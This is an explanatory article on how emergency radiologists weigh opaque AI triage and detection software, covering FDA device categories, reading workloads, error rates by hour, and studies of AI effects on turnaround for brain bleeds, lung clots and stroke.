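# How radiologists decide whether to trust AI in emergency imaging when there is no time to check it

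## How AI recommendations reach a radiologist reading emergency scans

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images. In emergency work, they read CT scans and X-rays of people with head injuries, chest pain or sudden weakness while other doctors wait for the results to decide on treatment. Many hospitals now also run artificial intelligence (AI) software on these scans. The software can show a short verdict beside the images, such as "bleed suspected" or "no clot found", usually without reasons. The radiologist must then decide how much to rely on it, often while other scans are waiting.

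### One head CT, from the scanner to the treating doctor

Suppose a man falls, hits his head and arrives at the emergency department confused. The emergency doctor orders a CT of the head without contrast dye, mainly to look for intracranial hemorrhage (ICH), which is bleeding inside the skull. A technologist runs the scan, and the scanner sends a stack of cross-sectional images to the hospital's archive. The scan also joins the worklist, the queue of examinations waiting to be read. When its turn comes, a radiologist scrolls through the images, compares them with any older ones and dictates a report. In teaching hospitals, a trainee often writes a preliminary report and a senior radiologist signs the final one. The emergency doctor gets the report, or a phone call if the finding can't wait, and decides whether the man needs a neurosurgeon, a drug to reverse his blood thinner, or overnight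 observation.

Reading time is the time the radiologist spends interpreting the scan. Turnaround time ends when the report is available and includes the wait in the queue, though studies start measuring it at different points. Most emergency AI is designed to shorten the wait.

The software typically receives its copy of the images about when the scan joins the queue, so it may finish before any radiologist has looked at them. Its output can then affect the man's care in four ways.

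It can change the order of the queue, so that his scan comes up third instead of fifteenth. The radiologist may notice nothing except that the scan arrived early, although a reader who knows how the queue works can guess why. It can send an alert, either a banner in the reading software or a message to someone's phone. The recipient need not be a radiologist: a stroke team can learn of a suspected clot before anyone has read the scan. It can mark the image itself, with a box, an outline or a heat map, which is a coloured overlay showing the regions that most influenced the output. And it can draft the report, leaving the radiologist to correct the text and sign it. (AI also works further upstream, in producing the images, but there it offers no verdict to accept or reject.)

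*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes a platform that a large US academic health system uses to look for pulmonary embolism (PE), a clot blocking an artery in the lungs. The software labels each scan as either PE detected or no PE detected. If it detects PE, it moves the scan to the top of the queue, shows a bright orange alert, and offers a preview of the key image slice with a heat map over the suspicious region. If it doesn't, the scan keeps its place in the queue and gets a grey indicator.

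The orange alert is a flag, a notice that the scan probably shows a particular urgent finding. The grey indicator is an AI-negative result, which means only that the software did not find the one condition it looks for. A head CT with no flag for bleeding can still show a tumour or a broken skull.

### What the software looks for

Emergency triage software uses AI to move suspected urgent scans up the queue or alert staff to them. Intracranial hemorrhage (ICH), or bleeding inside the skull, is one of three conditions that have dominated this software. Fresh blood usually looks brighter than brain on a plain CT, but a thin layer along the skull is easy to overlook.

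The second condition is PE. The usual test is a chest CT with contrast dye, which makes the blood vessels appear bright white. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain that each scan has hundreds of cross-sections, which the radiologist searches for dark gaps where a clot keeps the dye out.

The third is large-vessel stroke, in which a clot blocks one of the main arteries feeding the brain. Doctors can often pull the clot out through a catheter, but the brain tissue beyond it keeps dying until they do, so the software's main purpose is to get the right specialist to look at the images quickly.

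AI triage software is covering a wider range of findings. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such software as a medical device, cleared a product that triages CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis for nine findings. Hall (2026) reports in *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* that these include bowel perforation, pelvic fractures, abscesses and aortic aneurysms of 5 cm or more. The company's chief medical information officer told Hall's outlet that even a CT ordered as routine can need urgent attention. In such cases, the software's flag may be the first sign of a problem, whereas in other cases the software checks for something the emergency doctor already suspects.

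### What regulators let each kind of tool show

Triage software has its own legal category in the United States, which began in February 2018 when the FDA authorised ContaCT, a stroke tool from Viz.ai. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) allows the software to notify a designated list of clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is ready for review, but not to mark or highlight a location in the original image or remove a scan from the queue. Normal reading continues in parallel and remains the default for every patient. Tools for intracranial haemorrhage (ICH) have come to market under the same rule, including CuraRad-ICH, which the FDA cleared in April 2020 (FDA, 2020).

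Three related categories cover software that does more to interpret the scan. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* lists all four categories with their regulation numbers.

| Device type | US regulation | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification | 21 CFR 892.2080 | A scan moved up the queue, or an alert; no mark on the original image |
| Detection ("medical image analyzer") | 21 CFR 892.2070 | Marks that direct attention to parts of the image |
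| Diagnosis, for lesions suspicious of cancer | 21 CFR 892.2060 | A score for a finding that the reader has picked out |
| Detection and diagnosis combined | 21 CFR 892.2090 | Marks, together with an assessment of what they show |

DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, a recent detection product, detects suspected abnormalities and localises them on the image, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Software in the combined detection and diagnosis category may inform the diagnosis directly, but the FDA says it cannot replace a clinician's complete review, as quoted in ODT's *FDA Defines Radiological Computer Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* (2018).

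Triage and detection are harder to tell apart on the screen than in the table. The PE platform shows users a heat map, which seems to point to findings in the way the triage rule forbids. The two can be reconciled if the words "original image" are read to exclude the preview, which is a separate picture from the unmarked scan the radiologist reads. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for triage software is harder to reconcile with the heat map, because it limits the software to triage and notification and rules out any other information from the image analysis. If the platform is cleared for triage, a preview with a hot spot seems to conflict with that definition.

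Legally, a triage flag is a reason to read a scan sooner, not evidence about what the scan shows. The FDA's classification order lists, among the risks of these devices, that clinicians will use the notifications for primary interpretation or as an aid to diagnosis. But a radiologist who opens a scan marked with an orange banner already knows what the software found. So radiologists still have to decide whether to trust a triage tool, even though the FDA doesn't clear it to give diagnostic advice.

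The FDA has also declined to assume that radiologists will catch the software's errors. The AI company Harrison.ai had petitioned it to exempt all four device types from premarket review under certain conditions, arguing in part that users can readily detect changes that make a device less safe or effective. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. According to Carey, the agency said it may not be clear whether the reader and the software are both right about an individual patient's condition until after the software's output has led to a misdiagnosis.

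Software that drafts reports is at an earlier stage. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers the designation of First Read, an Aidoc tool that writes preliminary report text for chest X-rays. Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own drafting software in November. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA during development and priority in review, but not permission to sell the device. Harrison.ai's statement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes its product as investigational software that uses the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's clinical history. In August 2026 the FDA was still asking for public comment on how to regulate generative AI devices, which include report-drafting software.

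### How common these tools are

The best official measure of how widespread AI is in radiology is the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, though it doesn't show how many hospitals, if any, use each product. Radiology Business' *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals* reported that the list had 1,039 radiology devices in December 2025, nearly 80% of the total. By the September 4, 2026 update, it had 1,614 entries across all of medicine, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). If about three quarters of those are still for radiology, the list has roughly 1,200 imaging products. Only some of these are for emergencies.

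Figures for actual use are less reliable. Issue Number One, published by the City University of New York's journalism school, reports that around 30% of US radiologists used AI in their routine work in 2025, but cites no survey. Harrison.ai, in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, claims that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the country. The company was arguing for lighter regulation, so it had an interest in a low number. Both figures could be right, because a radiologist who has one PE tool and reads dozens of other kinds of examination without AI counts as a user in the first figure but adds very little to the second. Neither figure separates out emergency work, where use is probably above average, given the conditions triage software is designed to detect.

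When a hospital system adopts an AI tool, the tool processes many scans. Eight care sites adopted the pulmonary embolism (PE) platform between August 2019 and July 2022, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists in the years before and after adoption.

### What the radiologist cannot see

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values. Training tunes these values until the program's answers match those of experts on a set of example scans (over 15,000 for the PE platform). Given a new scan, the network combines the image's brightness values through many layers of arithmetic to produce a score, say between 0 and 1. The software flags the scan if the score reaches a threshold set in advance by the manufacturer. With a threshold of 0.5, scans that score 0.51 and 0.99 get the same orange banner.

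The user sees a label based on a score, which comes from arithmetic that no one can read as a chain of reasons. Opacity here means the user's practical inability to see why the system gave this result for this patient. Charles Kahn, a radiologist and journal editor, described the resulting puzzle to Knowable Magazine: "Is that really an abnormality, or am I missing something" that the AI has picked up? Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, argues in the same article that tools should report a confidence estimate instead of a bare yes or no. That would help users distinguish a score of 0.51 from one of 0.99, but it would not explain either score, because the network could produce a high score in response to a clot or to a streak of artefact beside it.

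People often confuse not knowing why the software flagged a scan with not knowing how often its flags are right. Emergency doctors act every day on blood tests whose chemistry they couldn't explain, because they know roughly how often the results are wrong. A radiologist could in principle treat an opaque AI the same way. The FDA's triage rule requires the labelling to summarise the device's diagnostic accuracy, with its statistical uncertainty, and to describe situations in which the device may fail. Conversely, a heat map may show which part of the image drove the result without showing how reliable the tool is.

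It may be more useful for a radiologist to know how accurate the tool is on scans like the one they are reading. Kottler gives the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. A radiologist who knows that can give less weight to a flag on a blurred scan without understanding how the network works. But someone has to teach them this, and in a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by Knowable Magazine, more than a quarter of responding physicians had received no training about AI.

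### Terms for accuracy and for trust

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with a disease whom a test detects. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 0.88 for PE software, so of 100 patients with a clot, it would flag about 88 and miss 12. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom the test clears. The pooled figure for PE is 0.86, so of 100 patients without a clot, 14 would get a false flag. *Prevalence* is the share of scanned patients who have the condition. If 10 of every 100 head CTs from an emergency department show a bleed, the prevalence is 10%. Sensitivity covers only patients with the disease and specificity only those without it, so neither gives the chance that a flag is right. That chance is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on prevalence.

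The other terms describe the reader. *Trust* is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the AI, and researchers usually measure it by asking. A radiologist might say in a survey, for example, that they don't trust the hospital's bleed detector. *Reliance* is what the reader does with the AI's output, so researchers have to observe it. The same radiologist may still rely on the detector at four in the morning by skimming the head CTs that carry a grey indicator.

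*Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, for instance by reporting a bleed because the software flagged a harmless calcification as blood. *Under-reliance* means rejecting the AI when it is right, for instance by dismissing a flag on a small but real lung clot as an artefact. Whether either term applies depends on what the patient actually had, which the radiologist doesn't yet know when reading the scan.

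*Automation bias* is the tendency to favor an automated suggestion over one's own judgment or contrary evidence, whereas over-reliance is an outcome. For example, a radiologist may notice a faint bright rim along the skull, see that the AI result is negative, and decide that the rim is nothing. A radiologist without this bias can also agree with a wrong AI result by independently making the same mistake, so a count of shared errors can't show on its own how much the software influenced anyone. Sources differ on what the term covers. Knowable Magazine uses "automation complacency" for the reduced vigilance that lets an AI's misses through, whereas the review article *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) counts both wrongly accepted negatives and wrongly accepted flags as automation bias.

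## How much time an emergency scan gets and whether AI adds to it

A radiologist who doubts an AI result can look at the scan again only if there is time. That depends on how many scans arrive during the shift, how many people are there to read them and how often phone calls interrupt the reading. AI may shorten the time a scan waits in the queue but lengthen the time it takes to read.

### Seconds per image

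In 2022, vision scientists and radiologists writing in *Radiology* estimated how long a busy American radiologist can look at each image of a CT scan. They started from relative value units (RVUs), the points Medicare assigns to each examination to reflect the work involved. A radiologist in private practice generates about 14,000 RVUs a year. Eight weeks of holiday leave 221 of the year's 261 weekdays for work, so the daily load is about 63 RVUs. A CT of the abdomen and pelvis counts for 1.82 RVUs, so that load equals about 34 such scans. At an average of 679 images per CT, the radiologist has about 23,000 images to view in seven hours, or 1.1 seconds for each.

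Interruptions, breaks and conversations with other doctors take up part of the seven hours. If they take 90 minutes, the radiologist has 0.86 seconds per image, and the time for a whole scan falls from about twelve minutes to just under ten.

Nights can be worse. The same group cites a count of phone calls showing that on-call radiologists took an average of 72 calls in a 12-hour overnight shift and spent 108 minutes on them. That is one call every ten minutes, so a scan that takes ten minutes to read is interrupted about once.

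Some of these inputs are old. The figure of 679 images dates from 2010, and it is probably too low now, since a CT of the blood vessels often produces more than a thousand. The workload figure holds up better. Radiology Business' *‘Remarkable’: Radiologists’ turnover odds double in short span* covers a study of over 39,000 US radiologists, in which turnover fell as workload rose, up to a tipping point, and then began to climb. Outside academic hospitals the tipping point was 13,380 RVUs a year, so 14,000 is a heavy load but a realistic one. In academic hospitals it was 8,820. Putting those numbers through the same calculation gives:

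| RVUs a year | CTs a day | Seconds per image, seven hours | Seconds per image, less 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 (the 2022 estimate) | 34 | 1.1 | 0.86 |
| 13,380 (tipping point, non-academic) | 33 | 1.1 | 0.88 |
| 8,820 (tipping point, academic) | 22 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The last row is too generous, because academic radiologists also teach and do research and so have fewer days for reading.

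Seconds per image is a slightly odd unit because radiologists scroll through a CT as if watching a film and skip many of the images. The scanner's computer often presents the same anatomy from three directions, and again with settings that bring out bone or soft tissue. Slices a fifth as thick produce five times as many images of the same head. Radiologists can also judge images very quickly. In one experiment they could tell normal from abnormal prostate MRI stacks at 48 milliseconds per image, but they only did better than chance, which is far less accurate than a patient needs. Recognising a lesion takes at least another half a second to a second of looking straight at it.

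Minutes per scan are easier to interpret, and measured times are close to the estimate. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) reports that radiologists at a US service who read scans remotely took an average of 8 minutes 25 seconds to read an unremarkable head CT before the service had AI.

### More scans, much the same staff

Workload has grown since 2010, and steeply outside office hours. Lamberts, Kasalak and colleagues (2025), in *Workload and diagnostic yield of acute neuroradiology scans during on-call hours*, sampled urgent head and neck scans from the evenings and nights of 37 random days in each year from 2009 to 2023 at a Dutch university hospital. The workload, measured in relative value units, rose by 130%, while staffing per shift stayed the same. Doctors ordered more CTs, and more of them were stroke protocols that image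 the vessels and blood flow as well as the brain. About 65% of the CTs showed nothing that explained the patient's symptoms, so most of the extra reading went into ruling out possible causes.

Hospitals have no large reserve of radiologists. In the United States, their number stayed between 11.1 and 11.5 per 100,000 people from 2010 to 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. *Long-term trends and projections of CT and MRI utilization* cites a 2025 UK census showing a 32% shortfall, with demand growing more than twice as fast as the workforce.

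Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* reports on an analysis of 46 million US examinations. The busiest quarter of radiologists read about 31% more studies than in 2018 and worked nearly 20% more shifts. If both figures describe the same people, much of the added work came from extra shifts, and the load per shift grew by only about 9%.

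Averages also hide the bad starts. Raza Mushtaq, a radiologist quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *How AI-Enabled Triage Helps Navigate Weekend Call Duties in Radiology* (2026), said that a weekend on call may begin with 60 to 70 cases already on the list. If those were all head CTs at eight and a half minutes each, the backlog alone would take nine hours. (Some of them will be X-rays, which go much faster.)

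Hospitals protect emergency patients from some of this by making other patients wait. The time from scan to interpretation for US office and hospital outpatients rose 177% between 2014 and 2024, with nearly all of the increase after 2021 (Imaging Technology News, *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise*, 2026). Triage software has the most room to help in these long outpatient queues.

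### Errors by workload and by hour

Reading errors were associated with busier shifts in a study by Vladimir Ivanovic of the Medical College of Wisconsin and colleagues. They used a quality-assurance database of 564 patients who had neuroradiology scans to compare readings that contained an error with readings that didn't. Madden Yee, in *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, gives odds ratios of 1.27 for higher shift volume, 1.69 for weekend reading and 1.18 for longer interpretation time, where 1 would mean no association. If 3% of weekday readings contained an error, an odds ratio of 1.69 would put the weekend figure at about 5%. The team found no association between errors and emergency or inpatient settings, which suggests that emergency scans are not especially error-prone in themselves.

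A smaller Dutch study also suggests a link between workload and errors. Ömer Kasalak and colleagues took 49 CT reports that were later corrected and worked out how busy each radiologist had been that day. Allegretto's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* reports that the average was 121% of the radiologist's usual output. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who reads more scans will make more mistakes even if their error rate per scan stays the same. Also, 15 of the 49 errors happened on days that were quieter than usual.

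The clearest figures on time of day come from a study led by Anika Patel at Mayo Clinic Arizona, in which 32 fellows (qualified radiologists in extra specialist training) read 10,090 body CTs. The study counted an error when a later correction affected the patient's care. The error rate was 2% by day and 3% by night, though nearly a third of the fellows did better at night. Madden Yee's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* also gives the rates for each half of the shift. Errors rose from 1.1% in the first half of the day shift to 2.6% in the second, and from 2.5% to 3.7% over the night shift. The rates for the second half of the day and the first half of the night were about the same, so hours already worked seem to matter as well as time of day. Kasalak's team saw no such rise late in the day, but with only 49 errors they could easily have missed one.

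Suzanne Chong and colleagues at Indiana University compared preliminary readings with final reports in a far larger set of 5.9 million examinations. The hour made almost no difference for common types of scan. For advanced imaging, Pearson's *Radiologist accuracy takes a hit overnight, especially with advanced imaging exams* gives major discrepancy rates of 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. The overnight rate is about 50% higher than the daytime rate, but the difference is only eight additional major discrepancies per 10,000 scans. These rates are less than a tenth of the fellows', probably mostly because the two teams counted different things. Neither study can fully separate the effect of the hour from that of other night-time conditions, such as sicker patients and fewer colleagues to ask.

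Ivanovic found that longer reading times went with more errors, the reverse of what one might expect if hurry causes mistakes. The most likely explanation is that difficult scans cause both. A scan of a patient with old surgery, a previous stroke and a faint new shadow takes longer to read and is easier to get wrong. A phone call partway through also lengthens the recorded time and interrupts the search. Looking longer can also introduce errors. In one study, what trainees noticed late in a search was more likely to be a false alarm than a real finding. Reading time alone therefore can't show whether a reading was careful, although lawyers have already based arguments on viewing times in court.

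In one direct test of the effect of speed, five radiologists read scans at their normal pace and at twice that speed. They averaged 3.2 major misses in 12 scans at the faster speed, compared with 1.2 at their normal pace. The effect was large, but the sample was tiny, and one of the five missed less when hurrying.

The 2022 group reviewed much of this evidence and concluded that it cannot yet support fixed limits on speed, caseload or hours. They accept that accuracy almost certainly falls at some point, but they say no one knows where, and they expect the point to differ between radiologists and between kinds of scan. A speed limit would also lengthen the working day or leave scans unread. As a cautionary precedent, they cite New York's 80-hour week for trainee doctors. Bertrand Bell, who headed the commission behind it, later described the limit as the product of informal reasoning on a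 porch. Shorter hours left trainees better rested, but a meta-analysis found no uniform benefit to patient safety.

This is a good argument against picking a number. It is a poor one for the current workload, which nobody derived from evidence either.

### What a flag does to the queue

Suppose five head CTs are waiting for one radiologist, each takes ten minutes to read, and the patient with the bleed is fifth. Without AI, the radiologist opens that patient's scan after 40 minutes. If AI correctly flags the scan and moves it to the front, that patient waits 40 minutes less and the other four each wait ten minutes longer. The total wait and the time available to read each scan stay the same.

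An AI flag saves ten minutes if only one scan is ahead in the queue, and no time if a radiologist is free. Adding a second radiologist to the same list roughly halves both the wait and the time a flag could save. A false flag delays the patients whose scans are pushed back, without helping anyone.

*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) tested triage software on 9,954 head CTs at one centre. Radiologists worked without the AI for seven weeks in 2021 and with it for about nine weeks later that year. The software came from Aidoc and flagged suspected bleeds in a pop-up window, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* Reports on scans with a bleed took an average of 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 minutes with it, a difference that could easily be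 due to chance. Sensitivity was almost unchanged (98.6% without AI and 98.9% with it). Specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%, which means false reports of a bleed rose from about two to about seven per 1,000 patients without one.

The final abstract of *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* gives the radiologists' positive predictive value with AI as 97.5%. The early online version gives 99.7%, which AuntMinnie repeats. The other figures show that 97.5% is correct. Of the 6,238 scans read with AI, 1,368 showed a bleed. At a sensitivity of 98.9%, radiologists correctly reported about 1,353 of those bleeds. At a specificity of 99.3%, they also reported bleeds on about 34 of the 4,870 scans without one. About 1,353 of the 1,387 reported bleeds were therefore real, which is 97.5%. A value of 99.7% would require only about four false reports.

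*Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found shorter times with AI. It compared 283 patients from June 2020, before a teleradiology network had AI, with 289 from June 2021, when it did. In the 2021 group, reports came 26.6 minutes faster on average, and radiologists got to the scans 13.7 minutes sooner. Overnight, both intervals were 26 minutes shorter. Several authors work for Avicenna.AI, which sells this kind of AI software.

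Patients with a bleed, about 12% of the total, waited 31.4 minutes less for assessment, but with so few of them the difference was not statistically significant. Even if it was real, it accounts for less than four minutes of the 13.7-minute overall average reduction. The rest must come from patients without a bleed, who on these figures were also assessed about eleven minutes sooner. Moving flagged scans forward can't speed up the assessment of scans without flags. A negative AI result may have helped radiologists work through the list faster, or June 2021 may have differed from June 2020, the first summer of the pandemic, in staffing or the number of scans.

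### Why the studies disagree

How much time an AI flag saves probably depends largely on the length of the queue. At Geisinger, a US health system, Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced machine learning in action*, let an algorithm upgrade "routine" head CTs to urgent if it detected a bleed. The median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes for upgraded scans and 512 minutes for routine ones, according to *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU*. A flag can save a lot of time when a routine scan waits more than eight hours, but emergency scans are already near the front of the queue. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, flags were associated with significantly shorter delays for outpatients and inpatients, but the reduction for emergency patients was not significant.

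But a wait of two and a half hours, as in Savage's study, surely left some time to save. Bleeds in the national teleradiology program took about 13 and a half minutes to read, so if reading took about as long at Savage's centre, over 90% of the turnaround was spent on something else. Some of that time may have come after the reading. If a trainee drafts the report and a senior radiologist signs it an hour later, a pop-up can get the scan read sooner without making the final report any earlier, though the treating doctor may already have had the result by phone.

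A randomised test at a large academic hospital used a different stopping point, the first report that reached the treating doctors. Its researchers ran bleed-detection software from Aidoc, the company whose software Savage's study also used, on 620 head CTs from inpatients and emergency patients. A computer switched off each flag with a probability of 50%. Scans with a visible flag took 73 minutes on average, and those with the flag switched off took 132. Because chance decided which flags appeared, the same staff and busy evenings affected both groups, which a before-and-after comparison can't guarantee. The size of the gain is quite uncertain, because the AI called only 122 scans positive and the times varied widely, with standard deviations larger than the means. The test is still decent evidence that a flag can shorten the wait at some hospitals.

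Few studies of AI software for detecting bleeds have strong designs. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found 32 studies of commercial bleed-detection software, of which about a fifth were prospective. Some impressive numbers also measure something other than time saved. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, the AI took about 59 minutes less than the radiologists to produce a result on emergency head CTs. An alert could come that much earlier, but a patient benefits only if somebody acts on it.

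### Alerts that go to the stroke team

In stroke care, the treating team gets the AI alert as well as the radiologist. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in four Houston-area stroke centres. All four began using Viz.ai software, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. When the software detected a possible clot, it sent an alert to the whole care team's phones within about five minutes of the scan. The team could view the images and message each other in the same app.

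Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy (removal of the clot by catheter), the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes after adjustment. The median had been 100 minutes. Nearly all of the gain came after the CT, as one would expect. The trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the group chat, which matters because a hospital could buy the chat alone. It also counted only patients who went on to have the procedure, so the result leaves out the time teams spent on false alerts.

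Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues (2026), in *CATalyze-AI*, found mixed results at two local hospitals in Catalonia that send stroke patients to a specialist centre in Barcelona. They compared 129 patients transferred before the AI was introduced with 136 transferred after. The main outcome, the time from arrival to the transfer request, did not change significantly, but patients reached thrombectomy about 31 minutes sooner. In the AI period, the local hospitals did CT angiography (CT with contrast dye to show the vessels) on 81% of patients, up from 28%, and the specialist centre repeated imaging in 42%, down from 79%. Skipping a second scan on arrival saves time whether or not anyone trusts the AI, though the new protocol may have encouraged the local hospitals to do the extra scanning.

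A faster report doesn't always mean faster treatment. In *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow*, average turnaround for the vessel scans fell from 30.6 to 22 minutes after a hospital introduced AI, with most of the improvement in trainees' reports. The time from arrival to treatment stayed the same, presumably because the stroke team was already looking at the images themselves.

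The largest claim comes from NHS England's *life changing ai support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025), which announced that an AI tool, Brainomix 360 Stroke, was getting patients treated more than an hour earlier and that thrombectomy rates at participating hospitals had doubled, from 2.3% to 4.6%. Rates at other hospitals rose from 1.6% to 2.6% over the same period, so thrombectomy was becoming more common anyway, and the hospitals with the tool started from a higher rate. The larger rise at hospitals with the tool is consistent with a real benefit, but nobody randomised the hospitals, and an hour is much more than the Houston trial found.

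### Time with the scan open

None of this gives the radiologist more time to think. An AI tool saves time only if it removes more work than it creates. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection and triage algorithms can even slow radiology down, because someone has to work out which detections are true. John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, made a similar point at a conference session in December 2026. His examples of the added work were opening a second system, deciding whether the AI's result belongs in the report, and entering it by hand (Hagland, *At RSNA, radiologists ask where AI actually saves time*, 2026).

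The US Department of Veterans Affairs' national teleradiology program measured how much time AI added. It used CINA, according to the dataset record by Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*. CINA is made by Avicenna.AI, whose employees co-wrote the study that found faster reports. The two results don't contradict each other, because one team timed the reading and the other mostly timed the wait.

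In *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program*, scans without a bleed took a median of 8 minutes 7 seconds to read when the AI had falsely flagged them and 6 minutes 53 seconds when it had not, a difference of 1 minute 14 seconds. Because only 2.7% of scans showed a bleed, false flags outnumbered correct ones by 4,464 to 1,192. The researchers concluded that where bleeds are this rare, the inefficiency may outweigh the benefit. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo later listed this burden among the factors that affect how useful radiologists find a tool.

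The average difference, which is the right figure for calculating a total, was 62 seconds. Over the 14 months with AI, this added up to about 77 hours of extra reading, which is less than 1% of all the time the radiologists spent on head CTs, or roughly four minutes for every bleed the software correctly flagged. Those four minutes seem worthwhile where a flag moves a bleeding patient forward by half an hour, but they bring no benefit where there is hardly any queue.

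The flag may not account for all of the 62 seconds. Calcifications and motion blur can cause software errors and also slow radiologists down, so some of these scans would have taken longer anyway. Radiologists did not, on average, read faster when the AI flagged nothing. Those scans took an average of 8 minutes 38 seconds, slightly longer than unremarkable scans took before the AI was introduced.

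Software that drafts the report could shorten the reading itself. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays, more than half of them from the emergency department. They first worked in the usual way, then reported the same X-rays again after a four-week break, using AI that sorted the list and proposed findings. The median time from opening an X-ray to finishing the report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds with AI. It fell to 12 seconds for X-rays classed as normal. For the 28 critical X-rays it fell less, from 3 minutes to just under 2.

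(The paper also has average turnaround falling from 876 minutes to 82, but the researchers started that clock at the beginning of each reading session and warn against treating it as a patient's wait.)

Some of the gain must come from clicking on suggested findings instead of composing a report, which would save time even if the radiologists looked at the image for just as long. They had also seen the same X-rays a month earlier. And a chest X-ray is one image while a CT has hundreds, so there is no reason to expect a fourfold gain on a head scan. The radiologists removed at least one AI finding on 47% of the X-rays, but added a finding the AI had not flagged on only 3%. The researchers measured speed, not accuracy, so it is unclear whether the software missed other findings that the radiologists did not catch in half a minute.

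## What wrong and late readings cost in an emergency

A misread scan harms the patient through what the treating doctor then does or fails to do. After a scheduled scan, days may pass between the report and the treatment, and someone may look at the images again in that time. In an emergency department, treatment can start within minutes of the first reading, and some treatments cannot be undone.

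The reader can miss a finding or report one that isn't there. A correct report can also arrive too late to give the patient the full benefit of treatment. And time spent on one scan delays every patient further down the queue, which is easy to overlook because the harm happens to someone else.

### A missed bleed before a clot-dissolving drug

Suppose a woman arrives with sudden weakness down her right side. The cause is probably a clot in a brain artery, but it could be a bleed (ICH), and the two can look the same at the bedside. A clot-dissolving drug may save brain tissue if the cause is a clot, but may be disastrous if it is a bleed. The US *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, 2026) therefore calls for hospitals to exclude bleeding first with a CT or MRI, done as fast as they can, for example within 25 minutes. Well-practised teams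 can give the drug in the CT scanner as soon as the plain head CT looks normal, which leaves hardly any time for a second reader.

The drugs have also become quicker to give. With alteplase, the older drug, the patient gets a tenth of the dose in the first minute and the rest by drip over an hour. If a radiologist notices blood on the images ten minutes into treatment, the team can stop the drip with about a quarter of the dose given. The guideline now recommends tenecteplase as an equal alternative, and a nurse or doctor injects the whole dose in 5 to 10 seconds. For bleeding after treatment, the guideline's first instruction is to stop the alteplase drip, or the tenecteplase "if still being pushed".

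After that, doctors can try to restore clotting with blood products and tranexamic acid. Medical Xpress' *Treatment outcomes of brain hemorrhage after thrombolysis for stroke* (2015) covers a study in which treating such bleeds was not associated with fewer deaths in hospital or less growth of the bleed. Doctors may have treated the worst cases most often, so the treatments could still help.

No trial could ethically measure what a clot-dissolving drug does to someone who is already bleeding. The nearest evidence comes from patients who bled after receiving the drug. *Mechanical thrombectomy in acute ischaemic stroke patients with pre-interventional intracranial haemorrhage* describes six such patients who then had their clot removed by catheter, and the bleed grew in five of them. In *Analysis of hemorrhagic transformation and intracerebral hemorrhage under combination therapy with alteplase*,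 which used Japanese reports of drug side effects, 54 of 187 patients with a brain bleed after alteplase died and another 102 did not recover fully. Doctors are probably more likely to report bad outcomes. Brain bleeds are also very dangerous without any drug. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) cites a mortality of 40% within a month. So there is no good estimate of how many deaths the missed reading itself adds.

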